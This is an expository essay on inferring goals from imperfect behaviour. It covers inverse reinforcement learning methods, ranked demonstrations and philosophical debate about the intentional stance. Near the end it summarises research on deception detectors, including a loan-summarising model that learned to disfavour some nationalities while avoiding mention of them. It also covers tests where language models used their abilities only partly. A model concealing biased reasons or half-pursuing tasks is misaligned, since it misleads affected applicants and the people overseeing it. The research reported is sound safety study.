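A friend who is only deciding where to drive her needs to know which place she prefers, but if the friend can do just one thing for her, the strength of each preference matters too. Suppose that on Saturdays she picks the cinema over the swimming pool 95 per cent of the time, so that the product of her carefulness and the cinema's lead is about 2.94. If she is equally careful on both occasions, the cinema's lead over the pool is about three times the bakery's lead over the gym, and the friend should buy her a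 cinema ticket. If she thinks about her Saturdays three times as carefully as her mornings, the two leads are about the same.

Villin and colleagues point out that this also holds for behaviour with later consequences. An expert twice as reliable as the observer assumes will act exactly like one of the assumed reliability whose scores are all twice as large, so the observer has to get the rationality parameter from a source other than the behaviour.

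Noisy rationality also assumes that people make a mistake less often when its consequences are worse. A woman who follows the smell of bread to the bakery whenever the wind blows from the east, no matter how much she would gain by going to the gym, doesn't fit this pattern. If the wind blows from the east on 73 per cent of mornings, the observer will conclude that she prefers the bakery, whether or not she does.

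### Where the rationality parameter comes from

Observers usually set the parameter using cases where they already know the goal. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) do this explicitly in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 places to visit, in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and fixed beliefs about which places are open, although every place is open. The pedestrian chooses a category, then a place in it that it believes to be open, and walks there by a near-shortest route. A neural network learns to infer the preferences, beliefs and destination from the walks.

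One of the methods they compare with the network uses noisy rationality. If a pedestrian is heading for $g$, the chance that its next step takes it to $v$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,\text{dist}(g,\,v)},$$

so steps that bring it closer to $g$ are more likely. They chose $\beta$ by checking the predictions against walks whose destinations they knew. This method comes close to the best possible performance in their town, because the simulated pedestrians really do walk in roughly this way.

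Doering and colleagues assume approximately rational agents, and say that strongly irrational or adversarial routes would break the link between intention and behaviour. Their network learned from walks that the simulator had labelled with the correct answers, and they don't claim that anyone could recover beliefs and desires from the walks alone.

The network also learned from the labels which explanation to prefer when behaviour changes. If a pedestrian used to visit a place and has recently stopped, the network can infer that the pedestrian believes the place is closed. That is sensible in a town where nobody's tastes change. If the woman at the fork stopped going to the gym, an observer trained in the simulated town would tend to infer that she believed it had shut, and would miss the possibility that she had lost interest or resolve.

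Other recent work gives the demonstrator more than one rationality parameter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who show a robot how to do a task while attending to only part of it. Someone might show it how to carry a tray without spilling anything, but not think about how close the tray passes to a sleeping baby. The robot draws the person's attention to the neglected part, and the person then gives more demonstrations. The method treats these as more reliable on the points the person now has in mind, and assumes the person's goal stayed the same throughout.

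*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a similar change to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a language model's answers supply the reward. Earlier methods fitted one rationality parameter to everything people did, or a separate one for each type of feedback, such as comparisons and corrections. This method lets the parameter depend on the answer the person is judging, because someone may judge short answers well but overrate long ones.

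Both changes make the behavioural model more realistic, but they also require the observer to know more. In the fork example, a separate parameter for Saturdays made it impossible to compare the cinema with the bakery. The robot's designers tuned their low and high parameters on feedback from simulated people. This tells them which values work well if real people's attention behaves as it does in the simulation.

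### Declaring how far short someone falls

An observer who doesn't know what kind of mistakes a demonstrator makes may still be willing to assume that they have little effect on how well the demonstrator does. Kim and colleagues base a method on this assumption. Each demonstrator has a number $\epsilon$, and the observer assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most that much. The observer doesn't need to know why it falls short.

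They describe behaviour by its occupancy, $d(s,a)$, the share of time that the demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less. The average score is then $r \cdot d$, the sum over all states and actions of the score times the share of time. The shortfall compares this with the best that anyone could do:

$$\text{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{d'} \, r \cdot d' - r \cdot d.$$

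The feasible reward set for a demonstrator contains every reward function $r$ for which $\text{SubOpt}(r,d) \le \epsilon$. If several people share a goal, the true reward function must be in all their sets, so the observer keeps only the reward functions that appear in every set. The observer can do this by linear programming, as with a single optimal expert.

On Kim and colleagues' scale, the two scores at the fork can differ by at most 1. The woman turns left, towards the bakery, on 73 per cent of mornings. If the bakery is better by $\Delta$, she loses $0.27\Delta$ on average by turning the wrong way. If the gym is better by $g$, she loses $0.73g$. If the observer assumes that she loses at most 0.1 on average, the bakery can be better by at most $0.1/0.27$, or 0.37, and the gym by at most $0.1/0.73$, or 0.14.

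Suppose a neighbour wants the same thing, turns left on 40 per cent of mornings and also loses at most 0.1. By the same reasoning, the neighbour's behaviour alone implies that the bakery is better by at most 0.17 or the gym by at most 0.25. Considering both people lowers the gym's limit to 0.14 and leaves the bakery's at 0.17. They behave quite differently and neither loses much, so the choice can't matter much to them.

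Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when some reward function still in the set would put that person's shortfall above the declared limit. But at the fork, the set never shrinks enough for the observer to tell which road is better. A reward function that scores every action equally makes everyone's shortfall zero, so it stays in the set whatever limits the observer declares.

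From the remaining reward functions, Kim and colleagues choose one that maximises the demonstrators' advantage over a baseline known or assumed to be much worse. For the woman alone, the baseline could be a coin toss. She turns left 23 percentage points more often than she would by tossing a coin, so her advantage is $0.23\Delta$. This is largest when $\Delta$ is 0.37, so Kim and colleagues would infer that she prefers the bakery.

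The conclusion depends on assuming that she does better than a coin toss, which is the same as assuming a positive $\beta$. This is in addition to the limit on her shortfall, which by itself bounds only how much she could be losing.

### Recovering a goal from people who all fall short

Kim and colleagues' main theoretical results are about when flawed demonstrators can reveal as much as an optimal one. They measure the remaining ambiguity by how far the truly optimal behaviour could fall short of the best possible under any reward function left in the set. If this gap is zero, the optimal behaviour is still a best choice under all of them. The results assume that the declared limits are correct.

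The first theorem says that the gap is small if some demonstrator, or some weighted mixture of demonstrators, behaves nearly optimally:

$$\text{gap} \le \lVert d - d^\star \rVert_1 + \epsilon,$$

where $d^\star$ is the optimal occupancy and the double bars add up the absolute differences. The proof is short. Under any surviving reward function the demonstrator loses at most $\epsilon$. Switching from the demonstrator's behaviour to the optimal behaviour changes the average score by no more than the distance between them, because no single score is above 1.

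If always turning left is optimal, the woman's distance from it is $0.27 + 0.27$, so the bound on the gap is 0.64, much larger than the true gap of 0.14. For someone who turns left on 99 per cent of mornings and loses at most 0.01, the bound would be 0.03. The theorem guarantees a small gap for demonstrators who are already nearly optimal, which is useful but not very surprising.

The second theorem doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Call a reward function wrong if the optimal behaviour loses more than some small amount $\delta$ under it, and acceptable if the optimal behaviour really is best under it. Suppose that for every wrong reward function, there is a demonstrator who meets two conditions. First, some acceptable reward function puts the demonstrator within $\delta$ of the declared limit. Second, moving from that acceptable function to the wrong one increases the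 optimal behaviour's lead over the demonstrator. The demonstrator then exceeds the limit under the wrong function, so the observer can discard it. The gap is therefore at most $\delta$.

Different demonstrators can rule out different mistakes, even if each is competent at only a small part of the task. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, each of which moves a demonstrator from one square to another. An optimal demonstrator knows the right action at every portal entrance. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked as if the others didn't exist. In the easier test, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second knew about two, and so on up to the twentieth, who was optimal.

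They compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational and chooses the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. The table shows the average loss of the truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward function, so lower is better.

| Test | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
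| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Twenty people who each knew one portal were nearly as informative as a group that included an optimal traveller. The maximum-entropy method learned almost nothing from them, because nineteen of the twenty walked past any given portal and the method treats what people do often as what they value. The comparison may be a little harsh, since the method used a rationality parameter of 1 for everyone and might have done better with a different value.

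A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that needed up to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and made a dummy call whenever a problem needed another. Kim and colleagues checked how often the learned scores ranked a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake. Their method did so 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent from scoring every answer the same.

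This is good evidence that an observer doesn't need an optimal demonstrator, at least in tasks that divide neatly into skills that different people have. But it doesn't cover a weakness that everyone shares. If all twenty travellers had walked past the same portal, none of them would have shown that going through it was better.

### Why frequency can mislead

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum entropy can keep a large error even when the data include someone nearly optimal. In their example, which resembles the choice at the fork, one reliable person almost always takes the better road and a crowd of unreliable people always takes the worse one. The observer knows the crowd is unreliable and gives each of its members a low rationality parameter.

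Even a low parameter has to be positive, so each unreliable person counts as a little evidence for the worse road, and enough of them will outweigh the reliable one. For instance, if the reliable person has a parameter of 5 and the others 0.5, the argument implies that 22 unreliable people are enough for the method to infer that the worse road is better by at least half the largest difference the scores allow.

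With declared limits, the observer sets the limit for unreliable people at 1, the largest possible loss. Their sets then contain every reward function, so these people have no influence. This seems the right way to treat people about whom we know nothing. Assuming that everyone tends towards the goal, even slightly, is a claim about each person, and it can do harm when it's false of many people at once.

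### The limit has to come from outside

The shortfall depends on the true reward function, which the observer is trying to infer. The woman loses $0.27\Delta$ if the bakery is better and $0.73g$ if the gym is, so assuming that she loses at most 0.1 already restricts what her goal could be. If she cares only about the gym, she loses 0.73, and an observer who assumes a limit of 0.1 has ruled out her true goal before observing any of her mornings.

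Her behaviour can't reveal this error either. The feasible set always contains the reward function that scores everything equally, so the observer never gets a contradiction that would show the limits were wrong.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and reducing them while monitoring how well the result performs on a validation set. But judging that performance requires a standard that doesn't come from the demonstrations. Generous limits are also unlikely to exclude the true reward function, but they rule out few alternatives, and the second recovery theorem requires limits close to the actual shortfall under some acceptable reward function.

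Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) make a stronger starting assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal, then add weaker ones with known limits on how far they fall short. In their example, a racing team wants to infer what its professional drivers are aiming for, and also observing test drivers and young drivers in training helps narrow down the possibilities.

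In the simplest case, the optimal expert always turns left, and a second person with the same goal always turns right and loses at most 0.3. Left must be at least as good as right, because the expert chose it, and better by at most 0.3, because that is the most the second person loses. When everyone fell short of optimal, their behaviour didn't show which turn was better.

Poiani and colleagues extend this to longer tasks. A weaker expert adds information only about actions that he takes and the optimal expert avoids, and he adds more the more often he takes them. If he turns right one morning in ten and loses at most 0.05, then turning right could be worse by as much as 0.5. He adds nothing if he does exactly what the optimal expert does, or if the limit on his loss is as large as the most anyone could lose, which is 10 points when the discount factor is 0.9 and scores lie between 0 and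 1.

They also show that estimating the narrower set is never easier in the worst case than estimating the set for the optimal expert alone, and that it can take many more observations if the weaker experts behave erratically. A racing team can probably collect enough observations, and it can also use lap times to estimate how far its young drivers fall short. But lap times measure this only because everyone already knows that racing drivers want to go fast.

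### Ranked demonstrations

It is often easier to say which of two attempts was better than to say how far either fell short. T-REX, a method that Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, learns a reward function from demonstrations that someone has put in order. If $r(\tau)$ is the total score of demonstration $\tau$, the method assumes that the probability of ranking demonstration $j$ above demonstration $i$ is

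$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{e^{r(\tau_i)} + e^{r(\tau_j)}},$$

and it chooses the scores that make the given ranking most probable. All the demonstrations can be poor. If a weak cook's third soup was better than his second, and his second was better than his first, the method can work out what was improving and aim for a soup better than any he has made.

The formula is again noisy rationality, but here it describes the person doing the ranking, so the demonstrator doesn't have to tend towards the goal at all. Suppose the woman at the fork wants to go to the gym but gets there only once a fortnight. If a friend who knows this ranks the gym mornings above the bakery mornings, T-REX will infer that the gym is better, even though she nearly always goes to the bakery. The observer has to trust that the friend can rank the mornings competently and does so by the woman's goals,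 not the friend's own views about exercise.

Brown and colleagues then tried to do the ranking without a person. Their later method, D-REX, trains a machine to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy act more and more at random and ranks the noisier versions lower. This assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance, so that adding noise makes things worse. If the woman wants the gym but turns left on 73 per cent of mornings, a copy that tosses a coin will get to the gym more often than she does, but D-REX will rank the copy below her and infer that she wants the bakery.

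Kim and colleagues show that ranking methods can also keep a large error, even if every ranking is correct. For example, suppose people can go to a bakery, a café or a gym, and only the bakery is worth anything. One person always goes to the bakery, one always goes to the gym, and two go to the café except for one morning in a hundred, when they go to the bakery. The rankings correctly place the bakery-goer and both café-goers above the gym-goer, but they don't compare the bakery-goer with the café-goers. Since the café appears in two of the three comparisons, the method gives it all of the score and the bakery none.

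Kim and colleagues' own method gets the right answer in this example because the observer has declared the bakery-goer optimal, whereas T-REX is given only the fact that the bakery is better than the gym. A comparison between the bakery and the café would give T-REX the missing fact, so the example doesn't show that ranking is the worse approach.

The two approaches also work together. If the observer knows that one demonstrator outscores another by at least some margin, that adds another linear condition on the reward function. Margins add up along a chain, so if Anna beats Ben by 0.2 and Ben beats Clara by 0.1, the best possible behaviour must beat the worst by at least 0.3. This excludes the reward function that scores everything equally. Rankings are less useful when demonstrators are equally good at different things, like the travellers who each knew one portal, because none of them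 is better overall.

### Learning how someone plans

All these methods require the observer to describe the demonstrator's competence in advance. Shah and colleagues wanted a machine to learn that competence from data, because assuming the wrong weakness can be worse than assuming none. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing. A machine trying to help him could then delete his draft so that he can write it again.

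One approach uses a neural network as an adjustable planner. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the planner until its behaviour matches the demonstrator's. If the planner is fixed, training can adjust the rewards instead.

Their first algorithm trains the planner on tasks with known rewards, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards for new tasks. Their second algorithm has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, uses it to make a first guess at the demonstrator's rewards, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

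Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated agents in small grids where seven squares gave rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal. Others saw only nearby rewards, gave in to tempting ones, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and each kind also had a noisy version. The middle column of the table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, averaged over all twelve kinds of agent. The right-hand column shows how often each method predicted an optimal agent's next action on new grids.

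| How the observer gets the planner | Reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns it, starting near optimality | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns it from a random start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. The method in the bottom row, which started with no assumption about competence, predicted behaviour best but inferred goals that were almost worthless. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the network found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour, but nothing ensured that this was the right pair. The prediction figures look low partly because several actions are often equally good.

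The benefits of learning were smaller than they appear in the table. All the methods there used the neural network, which plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-perfect choices, an observer of optimal agents collected 98 per cent of the reward, compared with 87 per cent for the first algorithm. But for noisy versions of the same agents, the exact planner collected only 9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that for some time machines would need to learn some things from data and rely on what is known about human biases for others.

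Later work has mostly taken that middle ground. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reports that attempts to learn people's decision procedures have often done better when designers built in known biases. Like *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the paper itself keeps noisy rationality and changes only how reliable the person is assumed to be.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) returns to using a planner that the designers supply. The method considers various explanations of a demonstration and uses the planner to work out how else a person could sensibly have carried out the task. Someone who walks around a table to pick up a cup may care about the route, but the detour suggests this only if they could have gone straight to the cup. The alternatives that the planner produces are therefore part of the evidence.

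### Whether the demonstrator must tend towards the goal

Noisy rationality assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance, and so does choosing a reward function under which the demonstrators outperform random choice. Starting a learned planner near optimality requires a stronger assumption. Shah and colleagues' first algorithm makes none of these assumptions. If the tasks with known rewards showed that a demonstrator always did the opposite of what she wanted, the algorithm could in principle learn to infer her goals by reversing her choices.

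Mistakes can even be more informative than good choices. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie on either side of a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one the person prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference.

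An observer can infer a goal from behaviour if the demonstrator would behave differently with a different goal and the observer knows how, even if the demonstrator isn't competent. We can infer the destination of someone who reliably takes the wrong turn as easily as that of someone who reliably takes the right one, once we know which of them we are watching. Inference is hopeless only when the behaviour doesn't depend on the goal, as with a woman who walks from habit and would turn left whatever she wanted.

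Allowing for a less than optimal demonstrator concedes less than it seems to, because the observer still has to learn about the demonstrator's optimism or wrong turns somehow. Every method that works without a competent demonstrator starts with goals the observer already knows, or with a ranking from somebody who knows them. An observer who has neither has to assume that people tend to do what gets them what they want.

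Even the weaker assumption that a person usually acts on her goals is ambiguous, because it may be true of her life overall but false of a particular choice. A woman who acts on her goals in 19 choices out of 20 may still give in to the smell of bread and go to the bakery on most mornings when she wants to go to the gym. Her good record in other choices doesn't make turning towards the bakery better evidence that she wants to go there.

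## The view that goals are relative to the observer's model

So far the observer has been trying to find out what the woman at the fork really wants, assuming that she wants something in particular. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is always an answer. In their view, a goal is part of a description of her behaviour. An observer who treats her as optimal has chosen a way of describing her, which may work well or badly, but they think no hidden fact about her goal makes that description true or false.

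### The lectern

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection to this view, which is that everything would have a goal if correct predictions were enough to establish one. We could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

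Dennett answered that describing the lectern as having beliefs and desires adds no predictive power, because we already knew it would do nothing and picked the beliefs and desires to match. Ascribing goals to people or chess computers does help us predict what they will do, and Dennett thinks that how much it helps is an objective fact.

The reward function that gives the woman a point for whatever she does is like the lectern's desire in that it adds no predictive power. The observer must already have her whole policy to write it down, and the policy alone gives the same predictions. In the ordinary explanation, however, we need "she wants bread" to predict what she will do when the bakery moves to the right-hand road. Dennett's test therefore excludes the point-for-everything reward function, even though Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can be almost as short as any other explanation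 of her behaviour.

The test doesn't exclude the sign flip, in which she wants to avoid bread and always takes the worst road for doing so. This hypothesis also predicts that she will follow the bakery to the right-hand road, and we need the supposed goal to make the prediction. Dennett excludes the sign flip earlier, because on his view rationality is part of what ascribing a goal means. An observer therefore doesn't need separate evidence that the woman isn't choosing the worst way to pursue her goals.

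### Two descriptions that work equally well

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anybody has found it. His example uses pictures made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few strays, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

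Listing which way the woman turned at the fork each morning for a year takes 365 bits. If she turned right on only ten mornings, an observer can instead write "always left, except on these days". Nine bits are enough to name a day, so the exceptions take 90 bits, and there is clearly a real pattern.

The same behaviour can fit more than one account of what a person believes and wants. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of a woman called Ella. The accounts mostly agree, but they sometimes predict different things, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each observer treats his own failed predictions as noise. Over the years both predict well, and neither can find a pattern in his failures that would help him improve. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs and desires, even if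 they disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life. He allows that some accounts are wrong. We can reject one if its defenders have to keep inventing stories to save it, for example that she thought the bullets in the gun were chocolates wrapped in foil.

Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought the comparison made the problem look too easy, because Brown and Jones would place different bets.

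Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns explanations that would never lead to different bets about behaviour. Dennett discusses such a case in a footnote, where two people agree about everything a machine will do but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which program it is really running. If he is right, there may also be no answer when two neighbours agree about everything the woman will do and disagree only about whether her pastries are lapses.

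Dennett's pictures also cast doubt on the idea that behaviour consists of a goal plus mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the brain contains a clean pattern of beliefs and desires, partly hidden by noise. Dennett made his first pictures this way, printing perfect bars and then adding stray dots. For another set, he scattered dots more thickly around five positions, then repeatedly chose a small window at random and gave all its dots the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, though he had never drawn any. A person's behaviour might likewise look like the imperfect pursuit of a goal even if there is no perfect version inside them.

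### Putting the intentional stance into mathematics

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems an observer could describe as perfectly rational. They consider only a system's outputs and how these depend on its earlier inputs and outputs. The observer chooses an imagined environment and a condition for success, and the system is optimal if no other system would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

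McGregor and colleagues prove that a system is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random, if and only if it is the only optimal system for some combination of environment and goal. There are usually many such combinations. A woman who always turns left is therefore uniquely optimal for some goal in some environment, and so is a lectern, if we count staying still as one of two things it could do. They doubt that an observer can tell agents from other things by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

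Random behaviour can also be the best a limited system can do. In a well-known puzzle, a driver needs the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always takes the first exit he reaches, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he leaves at each exit with probability $p$, he takes the second with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. So a driver who tosses a coin at every exit may be pursuing his goal as well as his memory allows. An observer who doesn't know about his memory would probably think he didn't care where he went.

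MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. For a proposed goal, they consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. In a single choice, this gives noisy rationality with every possible value of the rationality parameter $\beta$. They then find the value that best predicts the mouse and compare it with predicting by coin toss:

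$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\beta(\text{action})\right] - \log \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the first term is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2$, or −0.50, and the second is −0.69, so the score is 0.19.

| What the mouse does | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Moves towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
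| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always moves away from it | 0.69 |

The bottom row is there because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but the unsigned score shows how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. Measuring goal-directedness this way doesn't require assuming that the mouse is good at getting what it wants. But the score shows only that its movements have something to do with cheese. To conclude that it wants the cheese, the observer still has to assume that $\beta$ is positive.

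The score also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues measure the effects of the system's actions instead of the actions themselves. Suppose a baker moves his shop between the two roads at random and the woman can always see where it is. If she turns left from habit, she reaches it half the time, and her score for getting bread is 0. If she follows the shop, her score is 0.69. The observer can therefore use the score to distinguish habit from wanting bread, but only because the shop moves and the observer chose to measure whether she gets bread.

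In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues simulated an optimal agent crossing a grid to a known goal region, and repeated this with larger and larger regions. The agent's score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the method instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

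### Whether the examples show that there is no fact

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think any such score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and nothing about the system apart from that model.

In one of their examples, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random counts as optimal. They conclude that, without further conditions, the definition would classify any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't affect.

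This doesn't work against MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives every such mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that they all score 0. The mouse may still want cheese, and we could find out by putting some in the grid. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for goals, not necessarily a lack of goals.

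Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger argument is about how finely to describe a goal. If the mouse goes to the cheese, it may want that particular piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or later. Or it may just want to stop being hungry. An observer can always add another condition to a proposed goal and ask whether the mouse wanted that too.

Experiments such as swapping one piece of cheese for another, or offering the mouse bread, can settle many of these questions but not all, because the list of possible conditions never ends. If the mouse would always act the same under two descriptions of its goal, a helper can often ignore the difference, since the same piece of cheese satisfies both. The difference matters when the helper can do things that the mouse can't. A mouse that wants to stop being hungry might be content with a drug that removes its appetite, but one that wants to eat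 would not. The goal squares in MacDermott and colleagues' grid have the same problem, because a helper who inferred the narrower goal might go to great trouble to reach a particular square when another would do.

Other parts of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument show that goals are hard to measure, but there can still be a fact about what they are. When two mice compete for cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They explain that such calculations soon become unmanageable, but the rival may have been bluffing even if the other mouse can't work it out.

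They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that goals aren't directly encoded. However, the two tasks involved separating different sets of data, so running a network on both sets would presumably have revealed which task it had learned. The classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that there was no fact about which task each network had learned.

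### Measuring ability first

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had already proposed a way to keep ability and effort apart. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has for a goal it has been given:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

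A clumsy system scores 1 if it does its best, while a skilful one scores 0 if it doesn't use its skill. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this scoring could in theory deal with several of their examples.

The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if it measured equally well while building the tower. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers averaged 17 and the model's own towers averaged 16, it would score one half.

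Other tasks required two towers as close in height as possible. In some versions, the model also had to build the towers, and the simulation sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Longer conversations didn't explain the decline. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

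This is good evidence that using an ability is different from having it, and that an observer can measure the difference. But measuring it requires a known goal, as Shah and colleagues' method did. Everitt and colleagues tested only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They mention that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early could be competently pursuing brevity. They also have to assume that a model tries harder on the small task than on the large one, because a model that held back equally on both would seem to be doing its best.

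### Goals in language models

An observer of a language model usually can't rely on knowing its goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) encountered this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which they know that a model was trying to create a false belief, and this depends on what the model believed and wanted.

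Smith and colleagues explain that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. We know roughly what animals want in most situations (to feed, flee, fight or mate), so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. We can see a language model's actions but are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. It may not want to do well by the measure used in training, just as animals don't think about spreading their genes even though evolution selected them for it.

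A language model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. If researchers describe a new situation to see how the model responds, the description may change what it believes or prompt it to play a part. We can check what a person says against what they do, but in a pure conversation a model only produces text. If it makes two contradictory statements, it isn't clear which one expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act, such as those that write and run software.

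One of Smith and colleagues' examples resembles the woman who turns left from habit. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalising it if it mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but that further tests would be needed to tell.

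Looking inside a model may help to identify its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model that had to reach a goal in a grid. The researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location from its internal states, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Together, the map and the moves are better evidence that the model was pursuing the goal than the moves alone. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had chosen the goal, and a model could also use such a map to avoid the goal's location.

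### When the helper has to choose

For loan models and mice, the rival explanations usually predict different behaviour in some situation, so it makes sense to keep testing. The dispute with Dennett is about cases where no test is left, such as the neighbours who disagree only about whether the woman's pastries are lapses. Dennett's view implies that neither neighbour need be wrong. But a friend who is driving her has to choose where to go, and that choice depends on which neighbour's interpretation the friend accepts.

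The friend's need for an answer doesn't prove that there is one. The first two drivers in a country without traffic laws have to choose a side of the road, though neither side is the right one. But the friend's choice is less arbitrary than theirs, because it affects how her life goes. Dennett says that when two patterns are equally real, observers choose between them for their own practical reasons. That is reasonable for people betting on what she will do, but it is a bad rule for people who want to help her, because it would let the baker and the gym's owner each choose the pattern that brings them more business.

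In some cases, there is clearly a real question about which goal someone has, even when two accounts predict the same behaviour. Suppose she touches the baker's oven and pulls her hand away. On one account, she dislikes pain and is good at avoiding it. On the sign-flipped account, she loves pain and always fails to get it. Both predict the same behaviour, but the burn hurts, and this seems to be a fact about her that doesn't depend on how anyone describes her behaviour. Dennett also rejects the second account, because he thinks goals presuppose rationality, but it seems more natural to reject it because it is false.

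Dennett's view is more convincing about the pastries. In the evening she resolves to exercise, in the morning she enjoys her breakfast, and by noon she regrets it. All of these are facts about her, and it is hard to say what further fact would make one of them what she really wants. If the friend offers her a lift to the gym the night before, she will accept, then ask at the fork to get out at the bakery. The friend already knows she will do both, but still has to decide which choice to respect.

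## How wrong can the inferred goal be if the expert is not optimal?

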